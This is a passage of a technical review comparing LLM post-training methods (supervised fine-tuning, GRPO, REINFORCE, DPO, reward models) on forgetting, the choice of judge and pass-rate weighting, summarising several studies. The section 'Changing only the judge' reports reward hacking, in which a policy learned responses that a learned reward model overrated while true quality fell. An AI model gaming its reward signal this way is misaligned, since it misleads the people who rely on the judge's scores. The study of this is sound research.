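Several responses to a prompt can be equally correct, so very different policies can have the same success rate. If A is wrong and B and C are right in the toy policy from the first section, the starting policy $\pi_0$ is right 40% of the time, and the other three policies below are right 90% of the time. The last column gives the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ from the starting policy.

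| Policy | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Own right answers scaled up equally | 10% | 67.5% | 22.5% | 0.75 |
| Many small policy-gradient steps | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.78 |
| Imitation of a teacher who prefers C | 10% | 9% | 81% | 1.23 |

Scaling up both right answers by the same factor gives the closest policy at that success rate. A decomposition in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows why. Let $z$ be the old success rate and $\alpha$ the new one, and write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for a policy's distribution among right answers only and among wrong answers only. Then

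$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)= d(z,\alpha)+z\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0^+\|\pi^+)+(1-z)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0^-\|\pi^-)$$

The first term, $d(z,\alpha)$, is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $z$ and $\alpha$. It is 0.75 here, and no policy can become right that much more often with a smaller divergence. The other two terms are zero if the policy keeps its old preferences among right answers and among wrong ones. Imitating the teacher who prefers C adds 0.48 to the divergence without making the policy right any more often.

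Rejection sampling from the starting policy yields B three times as often as C, so training on its samples moves the model towards the always-correct policy nearest the start. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that policy gradient with pass-or-fail rewards also converges to that policy, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. One condition is that the policy fits each round's filtered samples almost completely before it draws new ones. Ordinary training takes one small step instead. B then turns up more often than C and gets reinforced more often, so its lead over C grows, which is why the third policy in the table differs from the second. The third policy is still much closer to the start than the imitator is.

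### Four methods and two sources of data

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. In the supervised runs, DeepSeek R1 wrote the math solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only correct answers. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Because a model can lose old skills as it learns new ones under either method, they trained dozens of models with each and compared the best trade-offs. Under reinforcement learning, the language models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as they improved at the new task. The supervised models reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial drops on those benchmarks, which were worst in the math runs.

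In GRPO, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the policy generates its own examples and wrong answers get negative weights. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy writes | REINFORCE with rewards 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Other models write | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

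SimPO is a preference loss like DPO's but without a reference model. In this comparison, its rejected responses were wrong answers from an outside model. REINFORCE retained about as much as GRPO, and SimPO forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning, so forgetting depended largely on the source of the data and little on negative examples.

The comparison between REINFORCE and supervised fine-tuning bears most directly on the weights view. Both give every correct response a weight of one and every wrong response a weight of zero, and they differ mainly in who wrote the responses. The supervised model also spent more of its training on hard questions, because every question in its set has a GPT-4o answer, whereas REINFORCE gets many correct samples from an easy question and none from a question the policy cannot solve.

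To find out what forgetting depends on, the team built a problem small enough for about 500 runs per method. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, "0" and "8" are both right. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost. When they plotted this forgetting against $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, averaged over the prompts of the *new* task, the runs from all methods fell along one curve, which explained 96% of the variance. A similar curve explained 71% in the language models. In the small problem, the divergence in the opposite direction explained 93%, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained at most 58%.

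If this divergence is what matters, supervised training on the right data should forget as little as reinforcement learning does. The researchers drew labels from the distribution over correct digits closest to the starting network's own and trained on them with ordinary supervision. This forgot even less than reinforcement learning and gave the best trade-off of any method. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network. On this account, who wrote the examples matters because it affects their distribution, and a fixed dataset with the right distribution would be enough.

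### Ruling out the KL penalty and the advantage

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the other differences between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning one at a time. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop on the tasks the model had not been trained on, including two safety benchmarks.

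Removing the KL penalty left the trade-off between learning and forgetting about the same, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. To test the effect of the advantage, the researchers replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, with the gain on the trained task first and the average drop on other tasks second. A negative drop is a slight improvement.

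| Trained task | GRPO | REINFORCE | Supervised, expert's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.4 / −0.5 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| General knowledge | 14.6 / −0.2 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 11.1 / 38.5 |
| Instruction following | 18.4 / 3.4 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 25.2 / 27.8 |

The drops support the view that who wrote the examples matters most, since the weights made little difference to what the model forgot. But the weights made a very large difference to what it learned. On Countdown, GRPO gained 60.4 points and REINFORCE gained 7.5, although in both cases the current policy wrote the answers and the same check scored them.

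The most informative experiment used supervised fine-tuning throughout and varied only which model wrote the correct answers: an expert (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct), the initial model, or the model as it stood at the start of each round. When two Qwen models trained on answers regenerated each round, they matched or beat the target accuracy they reached on the expert's answers, with mild forgetting or none. They forgot a lot when they trained on answers from the expert or the initial model. When the smaller Qwen model trained on general knowledge, it lost 11.9 points on other tasks with the expert's answers and 14.0 with its own initial ones, compared with 0.5 under GRPO.

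That last comparison is hard to reconcile with RL's Razor. Rejection sampling from the starting policy produces correct answers from the initial model, so training on them should lead to the nearest policy. Yet a small Llama model trained on such answers to instruction-following prompts drifted about twenty times as far as it did under GRPO. The small sample may explain this, because Chen and colleagues drew five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice, and fitting a handful of particular answers is not the same as fitting the distribution they came from. This hardly arises in the parity problem, which has only ten possible labels. Fresh samples avoid it because the policy seldom sees the same long response twice. When the model was trained on the initial model's answers, a lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model then fell short on the new task even with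 more passes over the data.

The link between drift and forgetting was also looser in these experiments. The correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variance.

Chen and colleagues attribute their results to the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised training minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, which penalises a policy for missing any response that the target $\pi^*$ gives. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which lets the policy leave out some of those responses. In a simulation where the policy was a single bell curve, reinforcement learning forgot more, as one might expect, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old task against 0.64 for supervised training. With two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, supervised training lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost almost nothing, because it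 could move one curve and leave the other alone. When the new task lay further away, reinforcement learning forgot too.

### How fresh the samples have to be

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so many developers add length penalties to GRPO to train models to reason more briefly. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead removed the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the baseline. They gave a reward of one to any correct answer within 3,500 tokens and zero to everything else. These changes reduce the method to supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own short, correct answers. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, this cut the average response from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy on five math benchmarks went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

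They then tried the same filter and loss with staler data. Seven times, the model wrote enough new answers for 50 training steps and then trained on them for one pass. Responses got only modestly shorter, and accuracy fell substantially. This is hard to reconcile with *Retaining by Doing*, where refreshing the data once per round was enough to prevent forgetting. But the two studies measured different things, and data fresh enough to prevent forgetting may still be too stale for a model whose reasoning length is changing quickly.

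Sampling temperature mattered as well. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier, so the samples no longer follow the policy's own probabilities. At 0.3 and 0.6, responses became too short and accuracy fell, sometimes collapsing. Training failed to converge at 1.2 and 1.5.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method works mainly because it uses on-policy data, but in their own results the weights on examples matter more than that conclusion implies. When they divided each response's loss by that response's length, instead of by the longest length in the batch, accuracy fell to nearly zero after about 250 steps. This changed only the weights, since the current policy still generated every example.

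### How correct answers can do damage

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model simple enough to solve to explain why another writer's answers can harm a model even when they are all correct. This simple model answers each prompt with one token, which expresses one of two possible meanings. Each meaning has several wordings, much as "4" and "four" are both right answers to 2 + 2. The model's softmax scores are linear functions of the prompt.

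They split the parameters into an average for each meaning and a deviation for each wording. For the same policy and prompt, supervised training and reinforcement learning move the averages in the same direction. The reinforcement learning step is the supervised step multiplied by the probability the policy already assigns to the right meaning. But supervised training also moves the policy toward the wording the teacher uses most, while reinforcement learning rewards all correct wordings equally, so a policy that starts with them equally likely keeps them equally likely.

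A preference for a wording can lead to a wrong answer because the model outputs its highest-scoring token. If the teacher strongly favours one wording of "yes", that token's score may rise on prompts where the answer is "no" and overtake every wording of "no". Liang and colleagues prove that a supervised model that has mastered one task will make errors on it for a while after starting the next, whereas the reinforcement learner makes none. The proof assumes exact average updates, prompts for the new task that are not centred on zero, and a teacher whose preference among wordings is stronger for one meaning than for the other. The gap in the average updates disappears if the teacher has no favourite wording. The supervised model's errors also disappear with enough further training in small steps.

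The assumption that the policy starts without a preference matters too. The toy policy in the first table began with a preference for B over C, and policy gradient strengthened that preference.

### Whether the writer is just another weight

A supporter of the weights view can accept all of this and reply that the writer sets only $q$, one factor of the effective weight $q\cdot w$. In Liang and colleagues' model, the factor that separates the two steps on meaning is the simplest kind of weight. The harm comes from how often the teacher uses each wording, which is also a weight, though nobody chose it.

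The reply matters in practice only if reweighting a fixed dataset can have the same effect as changing who writes the examples, and to some extent it can. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, gave each example the weight $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the starting model's loss on it and $\tau$ is the median loss. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05, so training concentrates on answers that were already likely under the starting model. Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on math this way, scored 0.8% lower on a math benchmark than with equal weights and kept 5.4% more of its accuracy on earlier kinds of data. The effect was larger in an image classifier. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its accuracy on the original task from 69.8% to 19.6%, while the weighted version kept it at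 65.2% but scored about five points lower on the new tasks.

But weighting can only change how much the responses already in the dataset count. Suppose the teacher in the toy case only writes C. The nearest policy that is always right gives B 75% of the time, and no weight on C will teach the model B. In general, if the dataset's support covers a fraction $s$ of the wanted distribution, even the best weights leave a divergence of $-\log s$ between what the data can teach and that distribution, which is 1.39 here. In the many datasets with just one answer per prompt, the weights affect only how much each prompt counts, not which answer the model learns. A scheme like Sanyal and colleagues' therefore protects old skills by making the model learn less from unfamiliar answers. Even when the dataset contains the wanted responses, imitating a very different writer takes some very large weights,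 which add noise.

Sampling from the policy also limits which answers training can reinforce. If the policy never solves a problem, its samples contain no correct answer, but an expert can supply one. This may be why the expert's answers produced both the largest gain in instruction following and the most forgetting in the table above.

So the reply is algebraically correct. But the weights view is testable only if the responses are fixed, and reweighting fixed responses cannot reproduce most of what a new writer contributes.

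### A case where the writer made little difference

The experiments so far changed several things along with the writer. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, avoided this by using distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Either model can write the text on which these probabilities are compared. The researchers independently varied the writer, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, using medical, scientific and arithmetic questions.

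The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. At the lower learning rate, scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of who wrote the text. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, teacher-written text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched pair. But the loss $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$ worked better on text that the student favoured. Student-written text also helped on harder versions of Countdown, though this advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

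These results conflict less with RL's Razor than they seem to. In ordinary supervised training, the writer decides both which partial answers the model sees and which token it should produce next. In distillation, the writer decides only the partial answers, and the teacher sets the target in every run. If forgetting depends on how far away the target is, changing the writer should have little effect, which matches the results. The results do count against the stronger claim that sampling from the policy protects old skills by itself. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports a compatible finding for models that handle images and text, where ordinary supervised training on samples from a simulated reinforcement learning run preserved prior knowledge better than standard supervised training did.

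The learning rate remains a problem for the earlier comparisons. Chen and colleagues trained their smallest models at ten times the lower rate that Piskorz and colleagues used, so some of the forgetting they attribute to off-policy data may come from large steps. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, searched over learning rates for both methods and still found a gap.

### Drift, forgetting and other outcomes

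Drift on the new task is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the old policy on new prompts protects old skills only if the new prompts resemble the old ones. In a small study, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted by almost exactly the same amount, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

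A few results are more closely related to alignment. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when models already trained for safety and helpfulness were fine-tuned on school math, their scores for both fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Chen and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary conversation, where it began with a 41.6% win rate against GPT-4. Its win rate was zero after supervised training on Countdown and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzle.

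Training methods can also differ in how well the resulting models generalise. Lambert describes an experiment by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to navigate city streets using compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Its accuracy per step on the changed task began at 80.8%, rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised training. The two methods differed both in how they weighted the examples and in who wrote them, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

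None of these measures tests whether the new behaviour is what people wanted. A policy that stays close to its starting point keeps its old faults as well as its skills. The main reinforcement learning comparisons here also used automatic checks of success, so they cannot show what on-policy sampling does when the judge makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. Comparisons of online and offline DPO are more relevant to that question because they use a learned judge to label fresh responses.

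## The view that it matters more who judges the examples

In most of the reinforcement learning comparisons above, an automatic check judged every response, so differences in judging could not explain why one method did better than another. In training on human preferences, the judge is usually a trained model. Two-stage training fits this reward model first and then runs reinforcement learning. According to the third view, two-stage training does better than DPO because of the reward model, and the rule that turns the model's scores into weights matters much less.

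*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this view. It starts with the puzzle of why two-stage training usually does better than DPO in published comparisons. A reward model learns about people's preferences only from their labels, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it cannot contain more information about those preferences than the labels do. New samples from the policy add no information either, because the same reward model labels them. This reasoning implies that two-stage training should do no better than DPO.

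### Why the detour should make no difference

Any policy can serve as a judge if we score each response by its log-probability under that policy, $s(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The main theorem assumes that the available reward models can produce exactly the scores that the available policies can. It also assumes perfect optimisation and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which favours policies that spread their probability widely. Under these assumptions, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the labels.

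The proof takes two steps. Both methods begin by minimising $-\log\sigma(s(y^+)-s(y^-))$ over the same set of scoring functions, so they find the same one. The best reward model is therefore $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the directly fitted policy. Reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus then aims for the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r}$:

$$\frac{e^{\hat r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\hat r(y')}}=\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\sum_{y'}\hat\pi(y')}=\hat\pi(y)$$

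The second stage only recovers the policy that the first stage already found in another form, no matter how few labels there are or which responses they cover.

With a reference model, the target becomes proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r}$, which is DPO's solution. This version also assumes that the policy class contains each loss's minimiser over all possible policies. Swamy and colleagues also analyse SPIN, which uses demonstrations as the chosen responses and the policy's own samples as the rejected ones. With a linear loss, its average update equals that of supervised fine-tuning, because lowering the log-probability of all the policy's own samples equally has no effect on average.

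### A gap on summaries

To find out where the theory fails, they trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise forum posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same 93,000 or so human comparisons. They also used DPO's loss for both kinds of training, with identical settings. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones. The conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates:

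| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO won by about six points with the same number of gradient steps. For the smaller model, a second pass over the human pairs added 2.5 points, while a round of online DPO in its place added 9.6 and used no new human labels. The online round also improved the model on the training objective itself, so GPT-4o's preferences do not explain the gain.

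### Testing the explanations

Fresh samples might be more useful simply because the current policy wrote them. Swamy and colleagues reply that nobody has explained why this would help when the labels on those samples come from a reward model trained on the old data. Another possible explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model, but both versions here had the same constraint, and in earlier work an explicit KL penalty did not fully close the gap.

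Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against the idea that redundant data make the problem easier to solve, as a few extra filled squares do in a Sudoku that already has only one solution. If redundant data had this effect, more online data should have helped further.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many policies, with pairs written by the fine-tuned model alone and judged by GPT-4o. Online DPO from the offline model still improved on that model, but online DPO from the fine-tuned model now only matched offline DPO. The researchers call this unsurprising, since the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of summaries. But it counts against the view that the judge matters most. The original six-point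 gap disappeared once the same model wrote the summaries for both methods, so part of that gap may have come from a difference in which model wrote them.

Their last test compared how well different judges generalise. An ordinary reward model predicted unseen human choices better than a policy scored by its log-probabilities, which did better than DPO's implicit reward. They ranked in the same order when each judge picked the best of many new summaries. The ordinary reward model was the better judge even though all three had the same starting model and labels, and these results don't explain why.

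### Judging can be simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reason is a *generation-verification gap*, which exists when checking an answer is simpler than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction.

Text has the same structure, because a policy must choose each token before it has written the rest. Suppose a summary has an opening and an ending, and the reward is 2 if the ending is accurate and 0 if it is not. The reference model uses two openings equally often. It writes an accurate ending 90% of the time after the first opening and 10% of the time after the second. A reward model only needs to check the ending. But with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy multiplies each opening's probability by the average of $e^{r}$ over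 its possible endings, which is 6.75 for the first and 1.64 for the second. After normalization, the first opening's probability rises from 50% to 80%, although the reward does not depend on the opening. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives this for responses of any length. At every token, the policy has to learn a combination of the reward and the reference model's probabilities for the rest of the response.

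On this account, two-stage training first finds a simple reward model and then considers only policies that are optimal for simple reward models. DPO searches among all policies, so it needs more labels to find a good one. This can hold even when the reward model is as large as the policy, because neural networks of any size tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage training amounts to fitting the labels over this restricted set of policies, provided that the policy class can represent the reward model's optimal policy and the simple reward models can represent the best policy's scores. For summaries, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best sample about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

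If the hypothesis is right, online training should not help when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Two-word summaries take little planning, and on them online DPO gained only about one point over offline DPO. The researchers then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the right order. To predict this score, a judge must in effect store the reference summaries, and a policy that had stored them could copy them out. Online DPO gained nothing on this test, although another offline pass still helped slightly, so the score had room to rise. Both tests used fresh samples from the policy, so fresh samples alone cannot explain the original gap. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should also close with enough labels. In a separate experiment, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points across all the dataset sizes tried, which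 could mean that even the full dataset was too small.

### A judge that cannot write the answer

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit rewards usually make worse judges but reject this explanation. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such cycles are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward reached 99.3% accuracy on unseen graphs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the same network did not generate any correct cycles.

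This is possible because an implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has risen since the start of training, not how high it is. Suppose the correct answers to a prompt have a total probability of one in a trillion. To score them one point above wrong answers when $\beta=0.1$, the policy needs to raise that probability by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which would still leave it at only about two in 100 million.

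They instead blame implicit rewards' sensitivity to wording. An ordinary reward model scores a network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses that mean the same thing tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one token can lower that of another with the same meaning. In one experiment, models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. When the researchers paraphrased those responses, ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while implicit rewards ranked about 2% correctly. In more realistic tests, ordinary reward models usually did better on paraphrased or translated responses, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to math and code.

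The wording explanation also fits the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L scores exact words and a judge that relies on them should have no disadvantage. The explanation may fit the two-word summaries too, since two words leave less room for paraphrase. The summarisation experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that the judge matters than to the generation-verification gap as the reason.

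### When a model cannot express the reward

The equivalence of DPO and reinforcement learning assumed a policy flexible enough to reach the optimum. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can produce the right answer. Shi and colleagues compare DPO with two-stage training, assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. If only the policy is misspecified, two-stage training is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better, and even online DPO may not match it. If only the reward model is misspecified, DPO is at least as good as two-stage training. If both are misspecified, either method can do better, unless the policy and the reward model can express exactly the same scores. In that case the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

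Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising A's probability relative to C's therefore lowers B's. The table shows the results for $\beta=1$ with unlimited, accurate labels.

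| Training | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, each pair equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the second row, labellers correctly prefer A to C, and DPO fits those labels but favours B, the best response, less as a result. In general, DPO finds the closest match to the true reward that its policy can express, and it weights each comparison by how often it appears in the data, even though nobody chose those weights. An accurate reward model avoids this problem because, once it has learned the three rewards, the frequency of each pair no longer matters.

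Scarce labels can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues consider a reward that depends on only $k$ of a response's $d$ features. With $n$ labels, a reward model can reach an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is of order $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about three times as large, ignoring constants. But the proof covers only two-token responses, and the reward model must search over sets of features, which is usually infeasible. For a practical method, they prove only an upper bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error holds only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and in that range the practical method's bound is larger than $d/n$. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a reward model trained by practical means needs fewer labels.

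Their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 are more direct. Two-stage training beat online DPO when the judge was perfect and half the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO won when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was mostly frozen, so a separate judge is an advantage only when it is a good one. In separate runs with 1,000 to 9,000 labels, ordinary reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when labels were scarce.

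### Changing only the judge

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing all three views in one experiment. Its framework trains the policy so that differences between the policy's implicit rewards match differences between a chosen judge's scores. Different measures of the mismatch give DPO, several of its variants, and the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, all of which have the weighted gradient described earlier.

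Two of their formulas matter here. The leave-one-out formula subtracts a response's implicit reward from its score, and then subtracts the average of the same quantity for the other responses. The softmax formula converts the scores and the implicit rewards into two sets of probabilities, and the weight is the difference:

$$w_k=\mathrm{softmax}_k(\eta r)-\mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

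where $\eta$ sets the scale of the scores. Human preferences are expensive to measure, so the researchers used a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true judge whose approval counted as success. They also trained a second reward model on that judge's choices, as a developer would train one on human choices. The table shows how often the true judge preferred the trained Llama 3 models to their starting points, so 50% means no improvement.

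| Formula | Who writes | Judge | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Starting model | True | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Softmax | Starting model | True | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Leave-one-out | Starting model | True | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| Softmax | Current policy | True | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Leave-one-out | Current policy | True | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Softmax | Current policy | Learned | 57.3% | 52.9% |
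| Leave-one-out | Current policy | Learned | 57.3% | 52.6% |

Replacing the true judge with the learned one lowered the result by 21 to 33 points. Switching between the softmax and leave-one-out formulas changed it by 0 to 10 points, and changing the writer changed it by 2 to 18. These ranges depend on which options the researchers compared. Both formulas were sensible, but the researchers compared a perfect judge with a reward model they describe as naively trained. Two good reward models would presumably have differed less. The researchers also trained each 70B model only once.

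The learned judge failed because the policy found responses that the judge overrated. The learned judge's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. As a result, online training with the learned judge did much worse than offline DPO, the opposite of the result with the Pythia summaries. One likely reason for the difference is that Swamy and colleagues used their reward model only once, to rank a single batch of samples, so the policy had little chance to exploit its errors. Sun and colleagues kept sampling from the policy as it changed. Sun and colleagues' offline pairs also came from the starting model, the condition in which the Pythia gap disappeared.

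### The formula or the information in it

A supporter of the weights view can reply that a judge affects the policy only through the weights it assigns. This is true of the summarisation experiments, where the reward model's scores determined which two of the 25 summaries entered the DPO loss. The other 23 got zero weight, and the loss did not use the scores themselves. As with the writer, though, the reply is true by construction. The remaining dispute is whether results depend more on the formula for the weights or on the information the weights carry.

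The formula can matter a good deal when the information stays the same. Gopalan and colleagues repaired DPO by adding an adjustable number for each response to the term inside the sigmoid, to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. In the policy's gradient, this changes only the weight on each pair. Llama 3.1 8B trained with the repaired method answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO on the same general preference data. But these weights are not a simple function of a few numbers, because the method has to learn the adjustments during training.

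But none of these formulas can correct a judge's mistakes. GRPO's rescaling keeps the judge's ranking of the responses, and DPO's sigmoid changes the size of a pair's weights but never their signs. If the judge prefers the worse response, both methods make that response more likely relative to the better one.

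## Whether the weight given to easy and hard prompts changes the result

When methods train on answers sampled from the current policy and graded by the same check, they differ only in how they weight those answers. Of the four weighting rules applied earlier to a batch of eight answers, rejection sampling and GRPO scaled the update according to how many answers were correct. This scaling determines how much the policy learns from problems it usually fails and from those it usually solves.

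### Each weighting rule climbs a function of the pass rate

The *pass rate* $p$ of a prompt is the probability that one sampled answer is right. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, each of these rules does gradient ascent on some function $h(p)$, averaged over prompts, and the rules differ only in $h$.

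Suppose the policy samples $N$ answers to a prompt. A right answer gets weight $b_s$ and a wrong one gets $a_s$, where $s$ is the number of right answers among the other $N-1$. The proof begins with a single answer and holds $s$ fixed. Since the policy draws its answers independently, the average update from this answer is

$$\sum_{\text{right } y} b_s\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\sum_{\text{wrong } y} a_s\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b_s\nabla_\theta p+a_s\nabla_\theta(1-p)=(b_s-a_s)\,\nabla_\theta p$$

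The first equality holds because the probabilities of the right answers sum to $p$ and those of the wrong answers sum to $1-p$. The next step averages over $s$, which follows a binomial distribution:

$$\kappa(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{N-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{N-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{N-1-s}$$

The average update is the same for all $N$ answers, so the average update for the prompt is $\kappa(p)\nabla_\theta p$. Since $\kappa$ depends only on $p$, it is the derivative of some function $h$, and by the chain rule $\kappa(p)\nabla_\theta p=\nabla_\theta h(p)$. If a right answer always gets a larger weight than a wrong answer would get in its place, $h$ increases with the pass rate.

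REINFORCE gives right answers a weight of one and wrong answers a weight of zero, so $\kappa=1$ and $h=p$. The leave-one-out method has the same $h$ because its $b_s-a_s$ also equals one for every $s$.

In rejection sampling, a right answer gets weight $N/(s+1)$ and a wrong one gets zero. The sum then simplifies to $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$, which approaches $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$, for large $N$. If the developer keeps sampling until there are a fixed number of right answers, $h$ is exactly $\log p$.

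GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a very large group, so $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $h = 2\arcsin\sqrt p$.

The correspondence also runs the other way. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, call $h$ a surrogate reward and give a recipe for designing an algorithm around it. A developer picks any differentiable $h$ and multiplies the leave-one-out weights by $h'(\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of right answers in the group. They also use the correspondence to interpret existing tricks. The developers of the Kimi k1.5 model drew problems in proportion to how often the model failed them. Combined with GRPO's weights, this multiplies $\nabla_\theta p$ by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is the derivative of

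$$\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The first term is half of GRPO's $h$. The second term is largest at a pass rate of 50%, so it discourages the policy from becoming certain. Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret it as a regulariser that keeps some probability on alternative solutions.

### How much more a hard prompt counts

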